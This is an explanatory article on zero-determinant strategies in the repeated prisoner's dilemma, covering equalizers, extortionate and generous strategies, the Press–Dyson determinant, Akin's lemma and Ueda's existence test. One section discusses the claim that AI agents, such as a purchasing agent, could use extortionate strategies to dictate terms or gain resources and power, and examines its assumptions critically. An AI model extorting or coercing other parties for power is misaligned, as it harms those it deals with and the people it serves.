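# Zero-determinant strategies and AI agents: how far one player can fix payoffs in a repeated game

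## What would it mean for one agent to fix another's payoff?

A zero-determinant strategy is a rule for playing a repeated two-player game that forces a linear relation between the players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson introduced the class in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). Their example, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, is the standard model of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but are each tempted not to. Engineers have since tried such strategies in network security and wireless communication, and some writers on AI safety see them as a way for one AI system to dictate terms to the others it deals with. The strategy fixes only the relation between the payoffs, and the payoffs the players actually get still depend on what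 the other player does. Most of the disagreement about what the result means for AI comes from confusing the relation with the payoffs themselves.

### The game, once and many times

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players, X and Y, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the conventional payoffs, with X's listed first.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
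| **X defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S, so players get more on average by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

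Player X, the enforcer, tries to control the payoffs, and Y is the opponent. In a single round, X can influence Y's payoff but cannot fix it. If X cooperates, Y gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting; if X defects, Y gets 0 or 1. Choosing at random does not help X, because Y still gains at least a point by defecting.

Repetition changes this because X can make its next move depend on Y's last one. A strategy in the repeated game gives the probability of cooperating after every possible history of play. A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of an opening move and four probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), which are the chances that X cooperates after mutual cooperation, after X alone cooperated, after X alone defected, and after mutual defection. "Always defect" is (0, 0, 0, 0). Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round,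 is (1, 0, 0, 1).

A player's score is its expected payoff per round over the whole game. If the game never ends, the score is the limit of the running average, which may not exist. In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997), Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund give the example of two players who cooperate for 10 rounds, defect for the next 100, cooperate for the next 1,000 and so on, so that the average never settles.

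Games that may end need a discount factor, a number δ between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. The score is then (1 − δ)(a₀ + δa₁ + δ²a₂ + …), where a₀, a₁, a₂ are the payoffs round by round. The factor 1 − δ keeps the score on a per-round scale, so a player who gets 3 in every round scores 3. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, interpret δ as the probability that another round follows. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten rounds if δ is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99.

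### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, already forces a relation between the players' scores. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it is (1, 0, 1, 0) in the notation above. It became famous by winning the computer tournaments that political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

Suppose X plays tit-for-tat. X repeats Y's moves one round late, so at any point X has cooperated either as often as Y or once more. Payoffs in a round differ only when one player cooperates and the other defects, and then the defector gets 5 points more. Y's total is therefore always either equal to X's or 5 points higher. Over an endless game, a 5-point gap has no effect on the average payoff per round, so the two players' averages are equal.

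X makes the two players' scores equal, but Y determines what that score is. If Y always cooperates, both players score 3. If Y always defects, both score 1, and if Y alternates between the two moves, both score 2.5.

The equality also requires an infinite horizon. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that tit-for-tat forces exactly equal scores only under that condition. With δ at 0.9, a Y that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each round after that, for a score of 1.4 against X's 0.9. Their definition of enforcement is strict, and it is the right one to use. X enforces a relation if it holds in expectation against every strategy Y could use, including strategies that remember the whole game.

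### From equalizers to extortion

Boerlijst and colleagues found strategies, which they called equalizers, that let X pick a number between 1 and 3 and make every opponent score exactly that number. For a target of 2, one of their solutions is (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3).

For example, Y averages 2 per round whether it always defects or always cooperates. If Y always defects, X never cooperates two rounds in a row, and cooperates one time in three after a mutual defection. In the long run, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds. Y gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, which averages 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds. Y gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, which also averages 2.

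| Y's strategy | Y's score | X's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2 | 0.75 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 |

In the most literal sense, player X fixes another agent's payoff when that agent gets the same score however it plays. In doing so, X gives up control over its own score, which can fall below the mutual-defection payoff or rise above the reward for mutual cooperation, depending on the choices of a player who has no reason to care. Boerlijst and colleagues noted that when both players use such strategies, called equalizers, neither gains or loses by switching to another strategy.

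Press came to the subject by accident fifteen years later. He tells the story in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge. He was searching by computer for stable pairs of memory-one strategies, and his program kept crashing at different points of the search space, all of which lay on a plane. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which was false at those points. Press showed the finding to Dyson, who sent back the general algebra a day later. Zero-determinant strategies get their name from this algebra, which works by making a certain determinant equal zero.

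The abstract of Press and Dyson makes two claims for a player X who knows these strategies. X can set Y's score, which is the equalizer again, or X can enforce an "extortionate linear relation" between the scores. The second was new. X chooses an extortion factor χ greater than 1 and forces its own gain above the mutual-defection payoff to be χ times Y's gain. With χ = 3, the relation is

s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1),

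where s_X and s_Y are the two scores. If Y always defects, both players score 1. If Y always cooperates, Y scores about 1.91 and X about 3.73. An opponent that wants more points for itself can get them only by giving X three times as many.

William Poundstone, who wrote a popular history of the prisoner's dilemma, summed this up on Edge as a proof that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". The mathematician Mike Shulman admired the paper, but by July 2012 he was tired enough of the hype to write a long blog post against it, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Sigmund and Nowak, two of the discoverers of the equalizers, acknowledged on Edge that they had missed the general class. Their only quibble was with the word "evolutionary" in the paper's title. They wrote that evolution happens to populations, while the opponents in the paper are individuals that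 adapt.

### Learners and what they are after

The more troubling conclusions depend on the opponent being a learner, meaning one that changes its strategy during play to improve some objective. Press and Dyson had in mind a player that adjusts its four probabilities to raise its own score and pays no attention to X's score or strategy. They contrast it with a player that recognises that X might change strategy, and can therefore refuse an unfair split in the hope of a better one.

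Both have close counterparts in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, a naive learner adjusts its own behaviour and treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. The blog post *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* contrasts this learner with agents that work out how their own moves will change what the other side learns. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the naive learner's assumption is correct when the other agents hold their behaviour constant and wrong when they are learning too. The assumption is therefore correct against an enforcer that sets its four probabilities and keeps them fixed, but the naive learner may still learn to produce the outcome that suits X best.

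Whether it does so depends on what it is trying to increase. This question hardly arises in textbook game theory, because the payoff numbers represent preferences the player already has, as Garrido-Merchán notes of the standard graduate text. A player who cared about something else would have different numbers in the table. With a trained agent, one person writes a payoff table to describe the situation, and someone else, perhaps long before, trained the agent on a separate objective, so the table and the objective need not agree.

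Suppose Y's objective is the sum of both players' payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to Y, a round in which only one player cooperates is worth 5, and mutual defection is worth 2. Y now does better by cooperating whatever X does, so it no longer faces a dilemma. Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* makes the same observation about prisoners who care about each other's sentences. Suppose instead that Y wants to score at least as much as X. Against the extortionate strategy with χ = 3, Y trails by about 1.8 points a round if it always cooperates but ties if it always defects. Y therefore keeps defecting, and both players score 1 a round.

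The relation between the scores holds in both cases because it concerns the payoffs in the table, whatever Y's motives are. Y's motives do matter for predicting how Y will play. McAvoy and colleagues define learning relative to an objective that need not be the learner's own payoff.

One can also try to include the motives in the payoffs. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, subtract a penalty from a player's score whenever that player acts against an internal value that the other player cannot see. They prove that no zero-determinant strategy exists once the scores include this penalty. Under some conditions, X can still keep a combination of the two scores above or below a bound, but it cannot force an exact equation.

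### The claim about AI systems

A company's purchasing agent that bargains every day with the same supplier's sales agent could adopt an extortionate strategy, because its developers built one in or because training led it there, and keep to it indefinitely. The sales agent, trained to bring in revenue, would earn more by giving way than by resisting. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* concludes that AI agents could use extortion to gain resources or power, with small groups of powerful agents the greatest concern. The textbook acknowledges that the models rest on "fragile assumptions" and cites ransomware and hostage-taking as support. Those cases show that threats often work on people, but they are weak evidence about zero-determinant strategies, which work through a pattern of replies rather than an announced threat.

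Liu and colleagues go further, summarizing earlier work as showing that a payoff controller can bring the game to any feasible equilibrium it chooses, provided that its opponent is rational and improves its own payoff. They have in mind a human controlling a learning robot, so people might control AI agents as well as be controlled by them. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) describes the research as having moved from asking how cooperation emerges to asking how to control other agents.

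In a more hopeful version, McAvoy and colleagues want an enforcer that makes both scores equal, so that a selfish learner playing against it can raise its own score only by raising both. The mathematics is the same as for extortion, but the enforcer chooses a different line relating the two scores.

The claim that an AI agent could dictate terms in this way combines four statements, and each of them can be false while the others are true:

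1. X can force a relation between the two scores.
2. The relation favours X.
3. Y moves to the point on the relation that X wants.
4. X knows the payoffs, Y's as well as its own.

The theorem shows only that X can force a relation between the two players' payoffs, and this requires a suitable game, enough rounds with the same opponent and a reliable view of Y's moves. X can choose, within limits, whether the relation favours X. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family as the extortionate strategies, and an equalizer may leave X worse off than Y. The claim that Y will change its play in response is a prediction about behaviour, and it fails when Y prefers equal payoffs to a higher payoff of its own, even though the relation still holds.

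Knowledge of the payoffs is the easiest of the four requirements to overlook, because worked examples supply the payoff table. X calculated the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If mutual cooperation is actually worth 4 to Y and X keeps the same probabilities, Y still scores 2 by always defecting but scores 2.67 by always cooperating. X believes it has fixed Y's score, but Y can change that score through its own choices. A purchasing agent faces the same problem whenever it has to guess what a deal is worth to the other side.

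## How can one player force a relation between both scores?

X forces a relation by adjusting its chance of cooperating in proportion to how far each round's payoffs depart from that relation. Because this chance must stay between 0 and 1, it cannot keep rising or falling, so the departures cancel out over a long game. Press and Dyson derived this result less directly, using a determinant. The explanation below illustrates both derivations with the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), their example of extortion with a factor of 3.

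This strategy enforces s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1). Most single rounds miss this relation, and the size of the miss is the deviation:

(X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1)

The deviation is negative when Y scored too much in the round for the relation to hold, and positive when X did.

| Outcome of the round | Payoffs (X, Y) | Deviation | Change in X's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | from 1 to 11/13, or −4/26 |
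| Only X cooperates | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | from 1 to 1/2, or −13/26 |
| Only Y cooperates | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | from 0 to 7/26, or +7/26 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | from 0 to 0, or 0 |

The last column compares what X did in the round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, with X's chance of cooperating in the next round. In every row the change is 1/26 of the deviation. X can choose this step size. Any positive value up to 1/13 enforces the same relation, and Press and Dyson used the midpoint of that range. A value above 1/13 would make X's second probability negative.

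Suppose Y always cooperates. Only the outcomes in the first and third rows of the table can then occur. X stops cooperating with probability 2/13 and starts again with probability 7/26, so in the long run it cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. Y gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, for an average of 21/11. X gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, for an average of 41/11. If Y instead flips a fair coin every round, X cooperates in 7/24 of the rounds.

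| Y's strategy | X's score | Y's score | X's gain over 1 | Y's gain over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 41/11 ≈ 3.727 | 21/11 ≈ 1.909 | 30/11 | 10/11 |
| Flip a coin | 2.5625 | 1.521 | 1.5625 | 0.521 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X's gain is three times Y's in the first two rows. In the third row both gains are zero, so the ratio is undefined, but the equation still holds because 0 = 3 × 0.

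### Press and Dyson's determinant

Three opponents prove nothing about the rest. Press and Dyson begin with all opponents that use memory-one strategies. Number the outcomes 1 to 4 in the order of the first table. X cooperates after them with probabilities p₁ to p₄, and Y with probabilities q₁ to q₄. (Press and Dyson list Y's probabilities from Y's point of view, which swaps q₂ and q₃.) The players choose independently, so after outcome i the chances for the next round are:

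| Both cooperate | Only X cooperates | Only Y cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| pᵢqᵢ | pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) | (1 − pᵢ)qᵢ | (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ) |

Four such rows, one for each outcome, form a 4 × 4 matrix M. The game is now a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

Over a long game, the fraction of rounds that end in each outcome settles to a fixed value. These four fractions, v = (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄), form the stationary distribution. Playing another round leaves them unchanged, so vM = v. For the example strategy against the coin-flipper, they are (7/48, 7/48, 17/48, 17/48). Each player's score is the sum of their four payoffs weighted by these fractions. The payoffs are S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1) and S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1), so the scores are s_X = v · S_X and s_Y = v · S_Y, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the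 results.

The equation vM = v can be rewritten as v(M − I) = 0, where I is the identity matrix, so the dot product of v with each column of M − I is zero. The four columns sum to zero, so the last is determined by the first three and can be replaced with an arbitrary column f. The determinant of the resulting 4 × 4 matrix is zero whenever f equals one of the other three columns, because a matrix with a repeated column always has determinant zero. The product v · f is zero in the same cases. When the three columns are independent, only one direction in four dimensions is perpendicular to all of them, so the determinant must equal v · f up to a constant factor.

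Adding one column of an array to another does not change its determinant. Press and Dyson add the first column to the second and to the third, and get this:

| First column | X's column | Y's column | Free column |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| p₂q₂ | p₂ − 1 | q₂ | f₂ |
| p₃q₃ | p₃ | q₃ − 1 | f₃ |
| p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

The second column no longer contains Y's probabilities, because the chance that both players cooperate plus the chance that only X does equals the chance that X cooperates, which Y can't affect. X alone controls the second column, and Y alone controls the third.

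Write D(f) for this determinant. Dividing by D(1), the determinant with a 1 in all four free places, makes the fractions in v add up to 1, so any combination of the scores is a ratio of two determinants:

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = D(αS_X + βS_Y + γ1) / D(1)

A determinant is also zero when one column is a multiple of another. X therefore picks the relation it wants, works out the matching free column, and chooses p₁ to p₄ so that its own column is a multiple of that one, which makes the numerator zero for every q. For extortion with a factor of 3, the free column is S_X − 3S_Y + 2, which is (−4, −13, 7, 0), the deviations in the first table. X's column is this divided by 26, or (−4/26, −13/26, 7/26, 0). Against the coin-flipper, v is proportional to (7, 7, 17, 17), and its dot product with the free column is 7 × (−4) + 7 × (−13) + 17 × 7 + 17 × 0 = 0.

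Y can do the same with the third column. If each player demands three times the other's gain, both equations must hold, and only scores of 1 and 1 satisfy them. Shulman gave this answer to a reader who asked what happens when two extortioners meet.

Another reader of Shulman's post, Kevin O'Bryant, noticed in August 2012 that the formula divides by D(1), which can be zero. This happens when the Markov chain has more than one stationary distribution, so that the long-run fractions depend on how the game began. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Malik, 2021) avoids the problem by assuming that play can get from every outcome to every other. A weaker condition is enough, because *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) shows that the stationary distribution is unique exactly when there is only one set of outcomes in which play can become trapped.

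The example strategy runs into this problem if Y cooperates except after mutual defection. If both players defect in the first round, they defect for ever and the scores are 1 and 1. If either cooperates in the first round, Y cooperates from the second round on, the game never reaches mutual defection, and the scores are 41/11 and 21/11. Both pairs of scores satisfy the relation, but the determinant can't be used to prove this because the formula gives 0/0.

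A vanishing determinant does not always mean a forced relation. If X plays the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0), which always repeats its own last move, X's column is all zeros. The numerator then vanishes for every possible relation, but X has forced none of them. Wang and Lin (2017) point out in *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that if Y plays the same way, the first outcome repeats for the whole game. They were studying strategies that never score less than their opponent, and had to check the cases with a zero denominator individually.

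### Akin's lemma

A shorter argument doesn't use the determinant and has no such gap. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) present it in an appendix to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, having adapted it from earlier work on equalizers. Its central step is now called Akin's lemma, although Akin credits it to them.

Let c_t be the probability, judged before the game starts, that X cooperates in round t, and let v₁(t) to v₄(t) be the probabilities of the four outcomes in that round.

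1. The outcome of round t fixes X's chance of cooperating in round t + 1. Averaging over the outcomes gives c_{t+1} = p₁v₁(t) + p₂v₂(t) + p₃v₃(t) + p₄v₄(t).
2. X cooperates in round t in outcomes 1 and 2 and in no others, so c_t = v₁(t) + v₂(t).
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c_{t+1} − c_t = (p₁ − 1)v₁(t) + (p₂ − 1)v₂(t) + p₃v₃(t) + p₄v₄(t).
4. Add this up over rounds 1 to T. On the left, c₂ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as do c₃, c₄ and so on, and only c_{T+1} − c₁ survives. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping.
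5. Both remaining terms are probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by T gives an average that shrinks to zero as the game goes on.

The coefficients in step 3 are X's column from the determinant. By Akin's lemma, the entries of this column sum to zero when weighted by the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes. The terms 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ are the chances that X switches from cooperating to defecting, and p₃ and p₄ are the chances that it switches back, so the lemma means that over a long game X must stop cooperating as often as it starts. For the example strategy, this gives 4v₁ + 13v₂ = 7v₃.

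The lemma applies to any memory-one strategy. For Pavlov, (1, 0, 0, 1), it implies that the outcome where X alone cooperates is as frequent in the long run as mutual defection. This constrains the game but does not force a linear relation between the two scores. A zero-determinant strategy has a column that is also a combination of the payoffs. In the example, the column is 1/26 of the deviation, so if the column averages zero, the deviation does too, and s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1).

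The five steps work for any strategy Y uses. Y's strategy affects the probabilities v₁(t) to v₄(t), but the argument holds whatever their values. Y may remember every round, know X's four probabilities, plan many moves ahead or be human. X's opening move does not matter either. Hilbe and colleagues add that the proof also applies to every game with two players and two actions, including games in which the players have different payoffs, although the four numbers X needs may then fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) extends the lemma to an X that responds to the last n rounds, by replacing single outcomes with histories of n rounds.

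The remaining conditions all concern X. It has to see the outcome of each round correctly, keep to its four probabilities, and make its random draws unpredictable, which game theorists usually take for granted. For example, X might draw a number between 0 and 1 each round and cooperate if it falls below the relevant probability. If Y can predict the next draw, it can defect against a cooperating X whenever the number will be low enough for X to cooperate anyway, and cooperate only when that will get X to cooperate in the next round. Against the example strategy, Y then scores about 3.01 and X about 1.42. Step 1 fails because Y chooses its moves to suit the draws, so X's chance of cooperating no longer depends on the outcome alone. A software agent is vulnerable to this if Y can reconstruct its random-number generator.

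### Opponents that remember more or keep changing

The determinant proof covers only a Y that uses fixed memory-one probabilities, so Press and Dyson needed separate arguments for more complicated opponents, which they put in two appendices. Akin's lemma makes both arguments unnecessary as proofs, but they are still useful because they explain what effect Y's extra sophistication has.

If Y repeats the cycle cooperate, cooperate, defect, it must remember its last two moves to tell whether it has cooperated once or twice. Against the example strategy, Y scores about 1.683 and X about 3.050. Their gains are 0.683 and 2.050, again a ratio of one to three.

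Appendix A shows that a memory-one Y could have obtained the same scores. X's next move depends only on the last outcome, so once that outcome is known, anything else Y remembers is unrelated to what X will do next. Press and Dyson call the longer memory "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator" to such an X. The scores therefore depend only on how often Y cooperates after each outcome. In this game the cycling Y cooperates 38 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 56 per cent after cooperating alone, and always after its own defections. A memory-one Y that cooperated with those probabilities would produce the four outcomes in the same proportions.

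The appendix shows that, against this X, Y can reach any pair of scores with a short memory that it can reach with a long one. Y may still need a long memory to work out what X is doing and which reply scores highest. The percentages in the example depend on X's strategy, so Y would have to play or simulate the game to find them.

Appendix B shows that Y cannot escape the forced relation by changing strategy so fast that the game never settles into a stationary distribution, even though the determinant proof covers only the stationary distribution. The cycling opponent is also an example of such a Y, if we treat it as playing always-cooperate for two rounds and always-defect for one.

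Press and Dyson's argument works because Y's probability qᵢ enters row i of the matrix M linearly, so averaging several values of qᵢ has the same effect as averaging the rows they produce. For each of the four outcomes, one can therefore average the probabilities Y used in all the rounds that followed it. These four averages form a fixed strategy for Y. Its stationary distribution matches the proportions in which the outcomes occurred, so the determinant proof applies to it. For the cycling Y, the averages are again 38, 56, 100 and 100 per cent.

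An opponent's learning therefore does not by itself break the relation. A program that retrains after every round still has some probability of cooperating in the next one, given the history so far, and the proof requires only this. Suppose a learner defects for 500 rounds, finds that cooperation scores higher, and cooperates for another 500. Over the whole game X averages about 2.36 and Y about 1.45, roughly halfway between the scores for constant defection and constant cooperation. Learning moves both scores along the enforced line, so X's gain is still close to three times Y's.

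If X changes its strategy, the column in step 3 varies from round to round, and the sum no longer gives one fixed relation between the scores. Press and Dyson accept that the result is less clear-cut when X adjusts to Y's behaviour, and advise X to change its strategy only slowly.

### How close the scores are after a given number of rounds

Infinite games do not exist, and the telescoping sum also gives a guarantee for games that stop. Its left-hand side never exceeds 1 in size, however many rounds have gone by. The physicist Masahiko Ueda, in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, turns this into a bound on payoffs. In the example strategy, a change of 1 in X's chance of cooperating corresponds to 26 points of deviation, so the total expected deviation over T rounds is

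26 × (c_{T+1} − c₁)

and lies between −26 and 26 for every T and every Y. After 1,000 rounds the average expected deviation is at most 0.026 per round, and after 10,000 rounds at most 0.0026.

Y can get as close to this limit as it likes. If X opens by cooperating and Y always defects, X cooperates for two rounds on average before it starts defecting permanently. Each of these rounds has a deviation of −13. X ends up 2 points below its score under mutual defection, and Y ends up 8 points above. Y can't gain more than those 8 points in this way, however long the game lasts. If X opens by defecting instead, Y gains nothing.

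The bound depends on both the relation and the step size. Shulman's version of the same extortion uses the largest possible step, which gives (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) and halves the bound to 13. Ueda suggests looking for strategies with small bounds, since they keep the scores closer to the relation. However, Press and Dyson warn that singular cases are more likely at the extremes of the step size.

Ueda also checked the bound by simulation, using the equalizer (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), which holds Y's score at 2 points a round. The bound for this strategy is 3, so Y's expected total after n rounds is always within 3 points of 2n. Ueda simulated a million games in which Y moved at random, and Y's total, averaged over those games, stayed within the bound.

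Since the bound holds after every round, the running averages don't need to converge. In Ueda's example, Y plays against tit-for-tat in alternating stretches of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the one before. Neither player's average converges, but the two rise and fall together because the totals never differ by more than 5 points. Akin had already allowed for averages that don't converge in 2012, and showed that the lemma holds for every value they keep returning to, so Ueda is not quite fair to him in saying that earlier work had to assume convergence. Akin's paper also contains the telescoped sum and its bound of 1. Ueda adds the translation of that bound into a limit on payoffs after any number of rounds.

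The limit applies to expected values, which average over the random draws in the game. In a single game, luck adds a much larger deviation. If Y always cooperates against the example strategy for 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation of the average deviation is about 0.32, more than ten times Ueda's 0.026. Y's score typically differs from 1.909 by about 0.09, and X's differs from 3.727 by about 0.06 in the opposite direction, so the ratio of the gains can easily be 2.7 or 3.4 instead of 3. Y cannot exploit this luck, because X makes a new random draw every round. But the effect of luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so it takes about 100,000 rounds to reduce 0.32 to 0.03.

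## Which payoff relations can be forced, and in which games?

X can write down any linear relation between the two scores and solve for the four probabilities that would enforce it. The solution works only if all four are between 0 and 1, which depends on both the relation and the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma X has a wide choice and can favour itself, favour Y, or fix Y's score. In other games X has far fewer options, and in some no zero-determinant strategy exists.

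### The choice of relations in the prisoner's dilemma

Each relation is a straight line, so two numbers describe it. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, use a baseline payoff, written K here, and a slope, written m:

s_Y − K = m(s_X − K)

The baseline is the score the strategy gets against a copy of itself. The slope is the number of points Y gains for each point X gains. To force the relation, X chooses a step size φ and cooperates with these probabilities:

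| Last round | X's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | p₁ = 1 − φ(1 − m)(R − K) |
| Only X cooperated | p₂ = 1 − φ[(T − K) + m(K − S)] |
| Only Y cooperated | p₃ = φ[(K − S) + m(T − K)] |
| Both defected | p₄ = φ(1 − m)(K − P) |

If the slope is at least 0 and below 1, the baseline K must lie from P to R, because p₁ exceeds 1 when K is above R and p₄ is negative when K is below P. Any K in that range works, since a small enough step size keeps p₂ and p₃ between 0 and 1. With the standard payoffs, X can therefore combine any of these slopes with any baseline from 1 to 3. At a slope of exactly 1, the baseline drops out of the equation and the scores are equal.

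The best-known classes are special cases. The last two columns give the scores of X and Y, in that order.

| Class | Baseline, slope | Relation in the example | Example | Y always cooperates | Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizer | any from P to R, 0 | s_Y = 2 | (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | 3.67, 2 | 0.75, 2 |
| Extortionate | P, 1/χ | s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1) | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
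| Fair | any, 1 | s_X = s_Y | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Generous | R, 1/χ | 3 − s_X = 3(3 − s_Y) | (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 |

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin first described generous strategies, which are the opposite of extortion. In the example, X falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by three times as much as Y does. After a mutual defection, the generous player cooperates 4 times in 11, whereas the extortioner never does. A Y that always defects can exploit this cooperation, leaving X with less than X would get by defecting too.

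The extortion factor χ has no upper limit, but each increase adds less to X's score. Press and Dyson calculate that against a Y that always cooperates, X scores (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and Y scores (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). Raising the factor from 3 to 100 increases X's score from 3.73 to 4.31, close to the limit of 13/3, which X can never reach. The same increase weakens Y's incentive to cooperate, because always cooperating then earns Y only 0.03 points a round more than always defecting, down from 0.91.

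Slopes above 1 are impossible, so X cannot make Y's score rise faster than X's own. Negative slopes are possible down to −1, though with less choice of baseline. At −1 the only baseline is 2.5, and X holds the sum of the two scores at 5, for instance with (2/3, 1, 0, 1). X then loses a point for every point Y gains, and their total is less than the 6 they would share by cooperating.

Hilbe and colleagues point out, however, that every unconditional strategy forces a line, even always defecting. If X always defects, only two outcomes can occur in each round, so the players' average payoffs must lie on the line between the two.

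### Why X can fix Y's score but not its own

If Y always defects, it gets 1 or 5 in every round, whatever X does, so X cannot hold Y's score below P, which is 1. X also cannot hold Y's score above 3, because if Y always cooperates, it gets 3 or 0 in every round. These limits apply to every strategy X could use, however long its memory, and equalizers can fix Y's score at any value between them.

The target depends on how readily X abandons mutual cooperation and how readily it ends mutual defection. According to Press and Dyson's formula,

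s_Y = [(1 − p₁)P + p₄R] / [(1 − p₁) + p₄]

In the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), both of these chances are 1/3, so Y's score is halfway between 1 and 3.

Under this strategy, Y loses in later rounds whatever it gains by defecting. A round in which X cooperates is worth 3 points more to Y than a round in which X defects, counting the effect on all later rounds. If X cooperates in the current round, Y gains 2 points by defecting, but X's chance of cooperating next time drops from 2/3 to 0, so Y loses an average of 2 points later (two thirds of 3). If X defects in the current round, Y gains 1 point by defecting, but X's chance of cooperating next time drops from 2/3 to 1/3, so Y loses an average of 1 point later. The gain and the loss cancel in both cases, so Y averages 2 points per round whether it always defects or always cooperates.

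X cannot fix its own score. If Y always defects, X gets 0 or 1 in each round and averages at most 1. If Y always cooperates, X gets 3 or 5 and averages at least 3. No strategy therefore gives X the same score against both opponents. Press and Dyson derive this result algebraically. The equations for fixing X's own score require p₂ to be at least 1 and p₃ to be at most 0. Only the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0) satisfies them, and it forces no relation between the payoffs.

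Press and Dyson suggest that X could also vary Y's score instead of holding it fixed, setting it according to some arbitrary property of Y's last 1,000 moves. If Y adapts to raise its score, it would develop that property, even if the property has nothing to do with the prisoner's dilemma, so X would in effect be training Y with the score as the reward.

### Ueda's test for other games

For ten years after Press and Dyson's paper, researchers found zero-determinant strategies game by game. Ueda (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, gave a general test for games with finitely many moves and no discounting. Take a relation and calculate the deviation, the amount by which the payoffs of a single round miss it. X can enforce the relation with a zero-determinant strategy exactly when it has two different moves of the following kind:

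- a move after which the deviation is never negative, whatever the other players do;
- a move after which the deviation is never positive, whatever the other players do.

The deviation must also differ from zero in at least one outcome, since otherwise there is nothing to enforce.

If X has two such moves and no others, it can build the strategy directly. After each round, it switches moves with a probability equal to the size of the deviation divided by the size of the largest deviation in the game. For extortion by a factor of 3, the deviation is −4 or −13 when X cooperates and 7 or 0 when X defects. Dividing their sizes by 13 gives switching probabilities of 4/13, 1, 7/13 and 0. The resulting probabilities of cooperating are (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which is Shulman's version of the example.

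X needs these two moves because a zero-determinant strategy makes the deviation proportional to the expected change in X's behaviour. If X has only two moves available, this is the change in X's chance of cooperating. If X has more, X assigns a number to each move, and it is the change in the expected number. That number can only fall or stay the same after the move with the highest number, and can only rise or stay the same after the move with the lowest. The deviation therefore never changes sign after either of these moves.

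The test explains the limits in the prisoner's dilemma. To hold Y's score at r, X needs one move that always gives Y at least r and another that never gives Y more than r. Cooperating gives Y at least 3 and defecting gives Y at most 1, so every target from 1 to 3 meets both conditions. To hold its own score at r, X would need one move that always gives X at least r and another that never gives X more than r. The first requires r to be 1 or less and the second requires r to be 3 or more, so no target meets both conditions.

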